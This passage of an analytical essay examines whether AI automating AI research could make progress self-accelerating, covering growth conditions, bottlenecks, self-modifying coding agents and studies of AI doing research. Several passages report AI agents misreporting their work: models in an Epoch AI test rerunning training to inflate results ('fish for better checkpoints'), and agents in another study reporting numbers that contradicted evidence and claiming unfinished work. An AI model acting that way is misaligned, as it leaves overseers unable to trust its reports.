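This constraint can affect both how long a round takes and how much it gains. Some calculations in training need the results of earlier ones, so faster chips can shorten a training run but more researchers cannot. When researchers repeat one another's work, a round of the same length yields less.

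Trammell argues that an AI company could not run every possible experiment at once, even with a huge number of chips. A model with 10 trillion parameters has 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible settings even if each parameter can only be 0 or 1. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose their experiments, and good choices depend on earlier results.

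AI researchers may still coordinate much better than people. New copies can begin with everything the old ones know, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell accepts that this could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

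He has no measurement of how fast parallelization technology improves, so his model shows how the standard forecast could go wrong but doesn't show that it will. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient. Researchers could then see at what size the groups start mostly duplicating work, and how much improving the coordination tools helps.

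### Growth spurts

A loop can also speed up and then stall because AI improves only part of what it needs to improve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. In their example, training a model takes two necessary algorithms whose computing costs add up:

1/*A* = 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>.

Here *A* is overall efficiency, and 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> and 1/*A*<sub>2</sub> are the resources needed to run the two algorithms. Suppose *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> both start at 1, and AI can improve only *A*<sub>2</sub>.

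| *A*<sub>2</sub> | Total computing cost | Overall efficiency *A* | Share of the cost due to the improving algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1% |

Even endless progress on *A*<sub>2</sub> cannot bring the total cost below 1, so overall efficiency can at most double. The last column also gives the elasticity of overall efficiency to *A*<sub>2</sub>. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in *A*<sub>2</sub> raises overall efficiency by about half a per cent. When *A*<sub>2</sub> has reached 100, the same improvement raises it by only a hundredth of a per cent.

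A loop can therefore meet the growth condition at the start of a spurt and fail it soon afterwards. The falling elasticity adds a negative term that approaches −1 as *A*<sub>2</sub> grows. The other terms in the condition must then total more than 2 instead of more than 1, even though one of them is shrinking towards zero.

But progress on *A*<sub>2</sub> is not wasted. Suppose that when *A*<sub>2</sub> is at 100, AI becomes able to improve the other algorithm and makes it ten times as efficient. Overall efficiency rises from 0.99 to 9.1, roughly ninefold. If *A*<sub>2</sub> were still at 1, the same advance would raise overall efficiency only from 0.5 to 0.91. Removing this kind of limit makes the following rounds much more productive, but it doesn't produce an instant jump, as removing a limit on results can. AI progress might therefore come in spurts, each beginning when AI becomes useful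 for a part of the work that had held back the rest.

### When results pay for the next round

A limit on results can also become a limit on the loop, because AI companies sell what their systems produce and can spend the money on chips, data and researchers. The illustration at the start leaves out this effect of results on ability.

Suppose the owner must pay for each round from the system's earnings, and the price of a round rises in step with ability. Halving the results then doubles the time needed to save up for each round. The owner can afford only five rounds in the period that once allowed ten. Ability reaches 32 instead of 1,024, and results reach 16 instead of 512.

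*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of feedback across a whole economy. In the model, discoveries in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks combined outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition in terms of money: each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

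In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Ord's objection to smooth equations applies here, since a minimum round length would make growth fast but finite. The simulation is still evidence that a small amount of automation in other sectors could greatly affect the loop.

Cunningham and colleagues show how economic feedback changes the growth condition. As before, *a* is the elasticity of new discoveries to past ones, *b* that of discovery to AI capability, and *c* that of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Without economic feedback, the condition *a* + *bc* > 1 is the same as *bc*/(1 − *a*) > 1. With economic feedback, it becomes

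*bc*/(1 − *a*) + *yd* + *cye*/(1 − *a*) > 1,

where *y* is the elasticity of economic output to AI capability, *d* is the combined elasticity of capability to training chips and data, and *e* is the combined elasticity of discovery to the chips that run experiments and AI researchers. The term *yd* describes output that pays for training, and the one after it describes output that pays for research. This version applies only if neither past discoveries nor spending on training could sustain acceleration alone.

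In an earlier example, algorithms improve at a slowing rate, with *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5. The first term is 0.67, so the loop alone does not make growth accelerate. If *y* and *d* are both 0.5 and *e* is 0.4, the economic terms add 0.25 and 0.17, the total rises to about 1.08, and growth accelerates. If *y* is then halved, the total drops to about 0.88 and growth slows again.

Some limits on results do not lower *y*. A tax that takes half of everything AI earns leaves less money for chips, but a 1 per cent rise in capability still raises the remaining income by the same percentage as it would without the tax. The tax slows the loop without moving it across the threshold. A cap on earnings can lower *y*. Once AI earns the maximum, further capability brings in no more money, so *y* falls to zero and the economic terms disappear.

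Cunningham and colleagues note that "economic output" can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. A growing company can buy more chips without much affecting their price, but a whole industry doing the same may drive the price up. They think feedback through company revenue is clearly happening already, and expect feedback through the wider economy to be slower. They warn that if progress still depends on more computing power, even small obstacles to deploying models will slow revenue growth and, in turn, improvement in the models.

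AI companies now fund most of their spending with outside investment, however. As long as investors expect large profits later, a company can keep buying chips even if customers adopt its products slowly. But if investors lose confidence, slow adoption could suddenly reduce the money available for research.

A software-driven intelligence explosion depends less on revenue because it uses a fixed stock of chips. A company could reserve its best model for AI research and not sell access to it. As long as the company could pay for electricity, limits on what that model may do in hospitals or law firms would then have little effect on how fast its successors improved.

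### Sorting Amodei's limiting factors

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes a list of limits that is useful for testing the distinction. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

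Amodei asks how much more intelligence would help with a given task, and what else the task needs. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from a cleverer biologist. He names five factors that could limit the benefit of more intelligence. He was mainly concerned with results in fields such as medicine, but each factor can also limit the loop.

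| Factor | Example of a limit on results | Example of a limit on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | A trial has to wait for patients to respond to a drug | Engineers need time to build chip factories |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the measurements to choose between theories | Developers lack training data for skills that nobody has written down |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | A small experiment may not reveal how a large model will behave |
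| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials for new drugs | A law could require a pause between generations of AI |
| Physical laws | A spacecraft cannot travel faster than light | Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how densely engineers can pack computing |

So the same type of factor, such as a shortage of data, can limit results, the loop, or both. A shortage of data about a rare disease limits what AI can do for patients but probably has almost no effect on AI research. A shortage of data about how to plan long projects could limit both results and the loop, since planning is useful in business and in designing better AI.

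The factors within the loop also affect it in different ways. Slow factories lengthen each round, and missing data reduces the gain from a round or limits how capable a system can become. If small experiments are misleading, researchers have to run more large ones, which makes each round longer and more expensive. A legal pause lengthens rounds for as long as the law is in force, while the minimum energy of computing limits how much computing a given power supply can support.

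Amodei adds that intelligence can loosen some of these limits over time. Better laboratory methods might replace slow animal experiments, and a better-designed trial might need fewer patients. He thinks about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. He also thinks more talented researchers could find such tools at least ten times as fast. As evidence, he says the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

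The CRISPR example is good evidence that researchers sometimes miss an opportunity for decades despite having what they need to see it. It is weaker evidence for a tenfold speed-up, because famous discoveries may not be typical of those still to come. Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI.

The same reasoning applies to limits on the loop. An AI system might find a way to predict the outcome of a long training run from a short one, and so shorten every later round. The minimum round length would then fall as AI improved, and acceleration would last longer than it would with a fixed minimum. But improvement could reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds shrank towards zero, which is physically impossible because every round includes some computing and no signal can cross a chip faster than light.

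## Whether skill at tasks predicts skill at improving AI

Researchers have begun to measure both abilities in the same AI systems. Some let coding agents rewrite their own programs, then record how good the new versions are. Others give AI models real problems from AI research and grade the results.

If AI systems rank in one order on ordinary tasks and in another on improving AI, that is evidence that the two abilities are separate. Low scores on improving AI are not enough, because that work may simply be harder. Similarly, a whole class may get worse marks in physics than in French because the physics exam is harder, but if the best students in French are among the worst in physics, the two subjects take different skills.

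The systems also need equal computing budgets, because a larger budget lets a system try more ideas. They need equal prior knowledge, because a system whose training data included the answer doesn't have to discover it. The comparison also needs more than two systems, because two unrelated rankings of the same pair disagree half the time.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change its own code only after proving that the change was worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a short program around it, and builds an archive of modified versions:

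1. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score and few existing children raise an agent's chances, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own tests, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

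The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. It solved 20 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, which involve changing real software projects, while the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50 per cent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included adding a tool for replacing short pieces of text, and making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best.

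The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so all the gains came from the program around it. The rule for choosing parents also stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that retrain their own models, but left this out because of the cost. Even without retraining, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

One version of the system had the original agent write every modification, to test whether better coders were also better improvers. Later agents might code better, but they never used that skill to produce the next agent. This version improved at first and then tapered off, while the full system improved further. This is direct evidence that skill at tasks carries over to self-improvement, at least when the improvement is itself programming.

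The gains also carried over to other models and tests, though unevenly. The best agent from the SWE-bench run had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it ran on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the first agent with the same model. It also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent. Both are programming tests, so they don't show whether the agents improved at anything else.

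Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Their own run gives some reason to doubt this, because two agents in the line that led to the best one, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

### Judging agents by their descendants

A high-scoring agent may have descendants that never improve, even when a weaker agent's descendants keep improving. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often an agent's score fails to match its descendants' improvement. In Chalmers's terms, an agent's own score measures *G*, and the quality of its descendants roughly measures *G*′.

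Their system scores an agent by its family, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

estimated potential = tests the family has passed / tests the family has taken.

The table works this out for two agents, with invented results.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own tests | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| First child | 25 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Second child | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Whole family | 75 of 150 (50%) | 85 of 150 (57%) |

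The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour agent A as a parent, because its own score is higher, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour agent B. The Huxley version chooses partly at random, so less promising families are still sometimes picked, and it becomes more selective as the budget runs out. It can also stop testing an agent that keeps failing, whereas the Darwin version runs a batch of tests on every new agent straight away.

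After each run, Wang and colleagues measured how closely the estimate the system used to choose parents correlated with the best score that any descendant of each agent had reached. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none. They did this for the two Gödel machines and for the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system that also relies on each agent's own score. To keep the comparison fair, they removed the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant from the family estimate.

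| Estimate | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin) | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Family score (Huxley) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted figures give more influence to estimates based on more tests. On SWE-bench, the family score is far ahead with weighting but only slightly ahead without it.

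Choosing by family also produced slightly better agents. All three systems started from an agent that solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32 and SICA's 30, although SICA's run broke down less than halfway through. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 20.3 per cent, and the three systems reached 30.5, 27.1 and 25.4 per cent respectively. A lead of two tasks in sixty could be luck. The difference in processor time is clearer. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, but some of that saving may come from running the tests in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

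In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent, beating the best human-designed agent using the same model. The improvement carried over to a related set of tasks that the system had not used, where the score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent, about level with a leading human design at 39.6.

### How much the mismatch shows

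An agent's own score weakly predicts the best score its descendants reach. The correlations are 0.27 to 0.44, so it accounts for roughly 8 to 20 per cent of the variation. This is weaker evidence than it seems that coding and self-improvement are different skills, because several features of the experiment would produce a weak correlation even if they were the same.

One is chance. If an agent can solve half of all such tasks, its score on sixty of them will differ from 50% by more than six percentage points about a third of the time. The best agents gained only 10 to 17 points over a whole run, so errors of this size would hide much of the true relationship.

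The structure of the agents' family tree would also weaken the correlation, even if better coders were always better improvers. A child's descendants are also its parent's descendants, so the parent's best descendant is always at least as good as the child's. Along a successful line, the agents' own scores rise while the measure of their potential can only stay level or fall. The first agent, which solved only 40 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, is automatically rated as having the highest potential.

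The agents also used different models for the two jobs. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and the cheaper GPT-5 mini took the tests. An agent's score therefore measures how well its program works with the smaller model, while its descendants' scores depend partly on how well it works with the larger one.

Finally, the agents had a common ancestor and used the same models, so they differed much less than AI systems generally do. Such similarity can hide a relationship. For example, height is a poor guide to success among professional basketball players, but it matters a great deal for becoming one. A cleaner experiment would have each agent produce, say, twenty children and compare the average gain for each agent.

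The mismatch is still a useful warning for anyone who runs such a search, and later systems use the idea. University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes one that also picks agents by their families. Other systems let AI change more of the process. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine improves a reviewing agent alongside the coding agent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that in Hyperagents, AI can change even the procedure for making modifications, and that the gains extend to several fields.

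But the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine both modify the program around a fixed model. Their results can't show whether skill at tasks predicts the ability to train a better model, which is a much larger part of AI research.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to discover a new training method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. Their target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO recently enough that neither model had seen it.

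On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. Over similar training times, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved only 15 per cent, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best, which can make a useless method look good. If results vary at random, the best of twenty identical runs will on average be almost two standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5's notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People working with such models have to recheck every result, and a self-improving system running without people could base its next round of changes on gains that weren't real.

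SDPO is a demanding standard because Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and most ideas that human researchers try fail. It would help to know what human teams could find with the same 3,000 hours. The study covers a single problem, so Sol's lead over Fable 5 is weak evidence about which model is better at AI research in general.

### Research without a fixed score

The models in Epoch AI's test had a number to raise, but in much of AI research people first have to decide what to measure and what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not look up the findings, and asked the papers' authors to review what the agents wrote.

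The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for experiments. They did all the engineering without help. But the reviewers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The agents were better at proposing research than at carrying it out. They proposed directions close to those of the original authors, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Neither spent half of its budget for model use, so that budget did not limit them.

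The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these systems never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, which was a poor use of fairly good criticism.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, had already argued that AI's effects will arrive slowly. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, reproduced nearly all of the failures, so a fault in the original software is less likely to have caused them.

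A larger test gave similar results. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on 15 open research problems and graded all 135 submissions. In 90 submissions the agent's paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not finished. GPT-6 Astra came close to passing on four problems, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three each, and Claude Fable 5 on two. The other five agents did not come close on any.

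METR gave models some research tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Where the models do well

The same METR study found rapid progress on tasks with definite answers. METR measures how long skilled people take to do each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the best models doubled every four months. The new version adds much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some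 abilities are still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Kirgis and colleagues list several tests in which AI agents beat human experts at optimisation, for example in training small language models.

A time horizon of eight hours applies to work like the test tasks, not to every job that takes a person eight hours. Choosing a research question and speeding up a program might each take a day, but they are quite different kinds of work.

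Some of these tasks are small improvements to AI. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers each spent up to eight hours speeding up a script that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This is a cleaner comparison than METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a whole company and had most of its key evidence redacted. But people steered the work throughout, so the pilot doesn't show what Fable 5 would have achieved alone.

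Companies report that their models have done larger pieces of work independently. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes Sol carrying out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague instruction. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. This is real AI development, although a model that trains a smaller one has not built its own successor. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page technical description of the models does not mention Sol's contribution.

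The Decoder also reports that, according to a comparison by Anthropic, people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. This could be consistent with the failures in open-ended research, because the percentage doesn't measure how important each decision is. If people make 5 decisions out of 100, and one of the 5 is which problem to work on, the other 95 may all depend on it. Anthropic limits its statement to incremental work between major changes of approach.

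The most impressive results are in mathematics. In 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account, in which a staff member who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR warns that a simple instruction can hide the human expertise involved in choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. Choosing the Riemann hypothesis took no special insight, because it was already among the most famous problems in mathematics and was precisely stated, which is true of few problems in AI research.

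### Is the gap about AI research or about checking?

AI has surpassed every mathematician on one problem and done worse than ordinary researchers on others. As with the French and physics exams, this reversal between people and machines means that the two kinds of work must draw on partly different skills. It is not yet clear whether this difference separates AI research from all other work.

Results from office work suggest that skill at tasks does not predict skill at improving AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. The table sorts the results by subject and by how easily someone can check the answer.

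| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Optimisation: agents beat human experts in several tests | Two research papers: reviewers rejected both. New tests of AI: none useful |
| Other work | Mathematics: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Philosophical arguments: worse than people. Epoch AI's office tasks: below the standard for employees |

Results differ much more between the columns than between the rows. If improving AI were a separate skill that current models lacked, they should do badly across the top row and well across the bottom one.

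Work that is easy to check suits reinforcement learning, so models get far more practice at it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It suggested that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Lack of practice may also explain why the agents in the shadow evaluations responded so badly to good criticism.

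Automatic checking also lets a model benefit from many attempts. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts, and the checker can pick out the correct solution. If expert reviewers must judge the work and the model gets only one attempt, it will almost certainly fail. Someone who saw only the outcomes might conclude that the model was better at the first kind of work, even though its chance of success per attempt was the same.

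### Cost, model generation and advance knowledge

Ease of checking does not fully explain Epoch AI's result, because a computer can score a new training method automatically. The chip time needed for experiments probably matters too. If a useful trial takes 100 hours of chip time, 3,000 hours allow only 30 trials, and random variation makes each result less informative. A proof checker may need only seconds and gives a definite answer. Repeating the study with ten times the chip time could test this explanation. If the models then came close to SDPO's gain, limited chip time would account for much of the gap. If they still fell far short, they would need better ideas or judgement.

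Cost cannot fully explain the gap, because it remained even when models knew the method in advance, which saves many experiments. Epoch AI also tested newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt SDPO and got the highest score of any model, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 did not match the human result even when given the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

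The models' age explains some of the contrast with mathematics. The shadow evaluations relied mainly on Opus 4.8, whereas the most famous proofs came from later models. Newer models are also better at research. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 did not come close on any of the 15 problems, while Opus 5.5 came close on three. If scores on hard-to-check research keep rising with each generation, that would suggest that research and other difficult work depend on one general ability, which has not yet advanced far enough. It would be evidence that the abilities are separate if several generations of models kept getting better at other difficult work but stopped getting better at research.

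### Do the rankings differ?

So far, the rankings of AI models give little sign that skill at tasks and skill at improving AI are separate abilities. Sol did better than Fable 5 in both Epoch AI's test and *Into the Unknown*, though by only one problem in the second. Fable 5 led a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, but *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compared it with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, not with Sol, so that result does not reverse their order. The three open-weight models in *Into the Unknown*, whose weights anyone can download, did not come close on any problem and also did worst on the requirements specific to each problem.

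This, together with the carry-over in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the gain from a newer model in METR's pilot, makes it likely that skill at tasks predicts skill at improving AI fairly well across current systems. The evidence for an independent talent for self-improvement is thin, and there is better evidence for a division between work with quick, reliable checks and work without them. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to follow roughly that division.

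AI research falls on both sides of that line, so a model's skill at ordinary tasks may predict some kinds of improvement much better than others. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives an example of each. An AI method made one widely used piece of chip code more than 15 per cent faster than the best human versions by executing a similar strategy better. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, human researchers invented a new training algorithm called Muon, which cut the time by 21 per cent. Although the percentages are similar, a better training algorithm can help with many different models, while faster code for one calculation helps only the programs that use it.

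Better automatic checks might let AI find more improvements of the second kind. Chen and colleagues argue that such checks would remove only part of the bottleneck in setting research directions. A person or a machine first has to decide that an idea is worth checking.

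## Which limits hold the loop back today

Choosing which ideas to check is only one part of AI research. A laboratory also needs training data, and chips to run experiments, run its AI researchers and train the finished model. AI is quickly increasing the supply of research labour. Whether this can make progress self-sustaining depends on how far extra labour can make up for shortages of chips and data.

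### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as gas and electricity can in heating a house. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like bicycle frames and wheels. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0, the firm needs them in fixed proportions.

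The table describes a hypothetical laboratory whose chips stay fixed while its research labour grows. Chips and labour are equally important at the start. Each entry shows the resulting research effort relative to its starting level.

| Research labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |

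Whenever σ is below 1, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. When σ is 0.5, for instance, research effort never quite doubles.

### Human judgement

AI agents have done badly at open-ended research, so people still make many of the most important choices. If their judgement complements the coding and testing that AI does well, a shortage of that judgement will hold back the whole loop.

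Cunningham and colleagues collected company figures on how much of the work AI has taken over. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests that the shortage of judgement is easing, although a win rate doesn't measure how much each decision mattered.

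Anthropic also reported that each engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies for research as a whole. If engineers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, then even instant coding could at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold rise would be impossible, so the other work can't be a strict bottleneck. If σ is 1, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive (8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.83). Every model in the note, published by METR (2026), gives a gain of more than twofold.

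The argument assumes that the new code is as useful and concise as the old. One reader replied that making code easier to produce lets a team test more product ideas but doesn't help it find good ones more often. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

Staff surveys give a wide range of answers. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful to the company as having its technical employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster than normal, which it considers very unlikely.

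In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 3 times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People may use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped as unimportant, so a gain in speed can overstate the gain in research. The workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR has tentative reasons to doubt the size of these numbers. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, imprecise questions and framing.

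### Chips for experiments

Experiments take a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its models.

More labour might reduce this need, because researchers with more time could design experiments more carefully, discard weak ideas earlier and run smaller tests. Sceptics answer that researchers eventually have to test ideas at a scale that uses a lot of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data from AI companies.

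The answer has large consequences in their model. Let *a* be the elasticity of new discoveries to past ones, and λ the elasticity of discovery to research effort. Once AI can replace human researchers, a software-driven intelligence explosion requires

*a* + λ > 1 if labour and computing power are substitutes, but

*a* > 1 if they are complements.

If *a* is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, progress accelerates if the inputs are substitutes, because *a* + λ is 1.2, which is above 1, and slows if they are complements. Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible that *a* exceeds 1, since discoveries would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI.

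One study used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds by raising its computing power per employee by a larger percentage than the change in relative price, then σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is above 1. The estimate was 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes.

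Their second version counts the number of experiments a company can run near the size of the largest models. Chips became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. In this version σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that labour is useless without more experiments.

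Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and methods:

| Data used | σ, with computing power as the input | σ, with large experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But the 0.89 in the last row is slightly below 1, so the inputs are not always substitutes even in the first version.

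The second version has a more serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing and assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. They based this ratio on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, but the estimate above puts experiments that year at nine times the final training runs. A wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, so one of the second version's two inputs has no real variation. This makes its result weaker evidence for a bottleneck than the consistent numbers in the last column make it seem.

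Whitfill and Wu do not decide which version is right. Their data come almost entirely from a time when humans did the research, and a laboratory with millions of AI researchers would be far outside the range they studied. Such a laboratory might need only smaller experiments, which would loosen the limit even if the second version is right.

### Training compute and data

Small experiments can replace large ones only if they show which ideas will work at full size. Some of the most important ideas in recent AI would have been hard to recognise in small experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that most of the gains they could trace came from advances that help much more at large scale.

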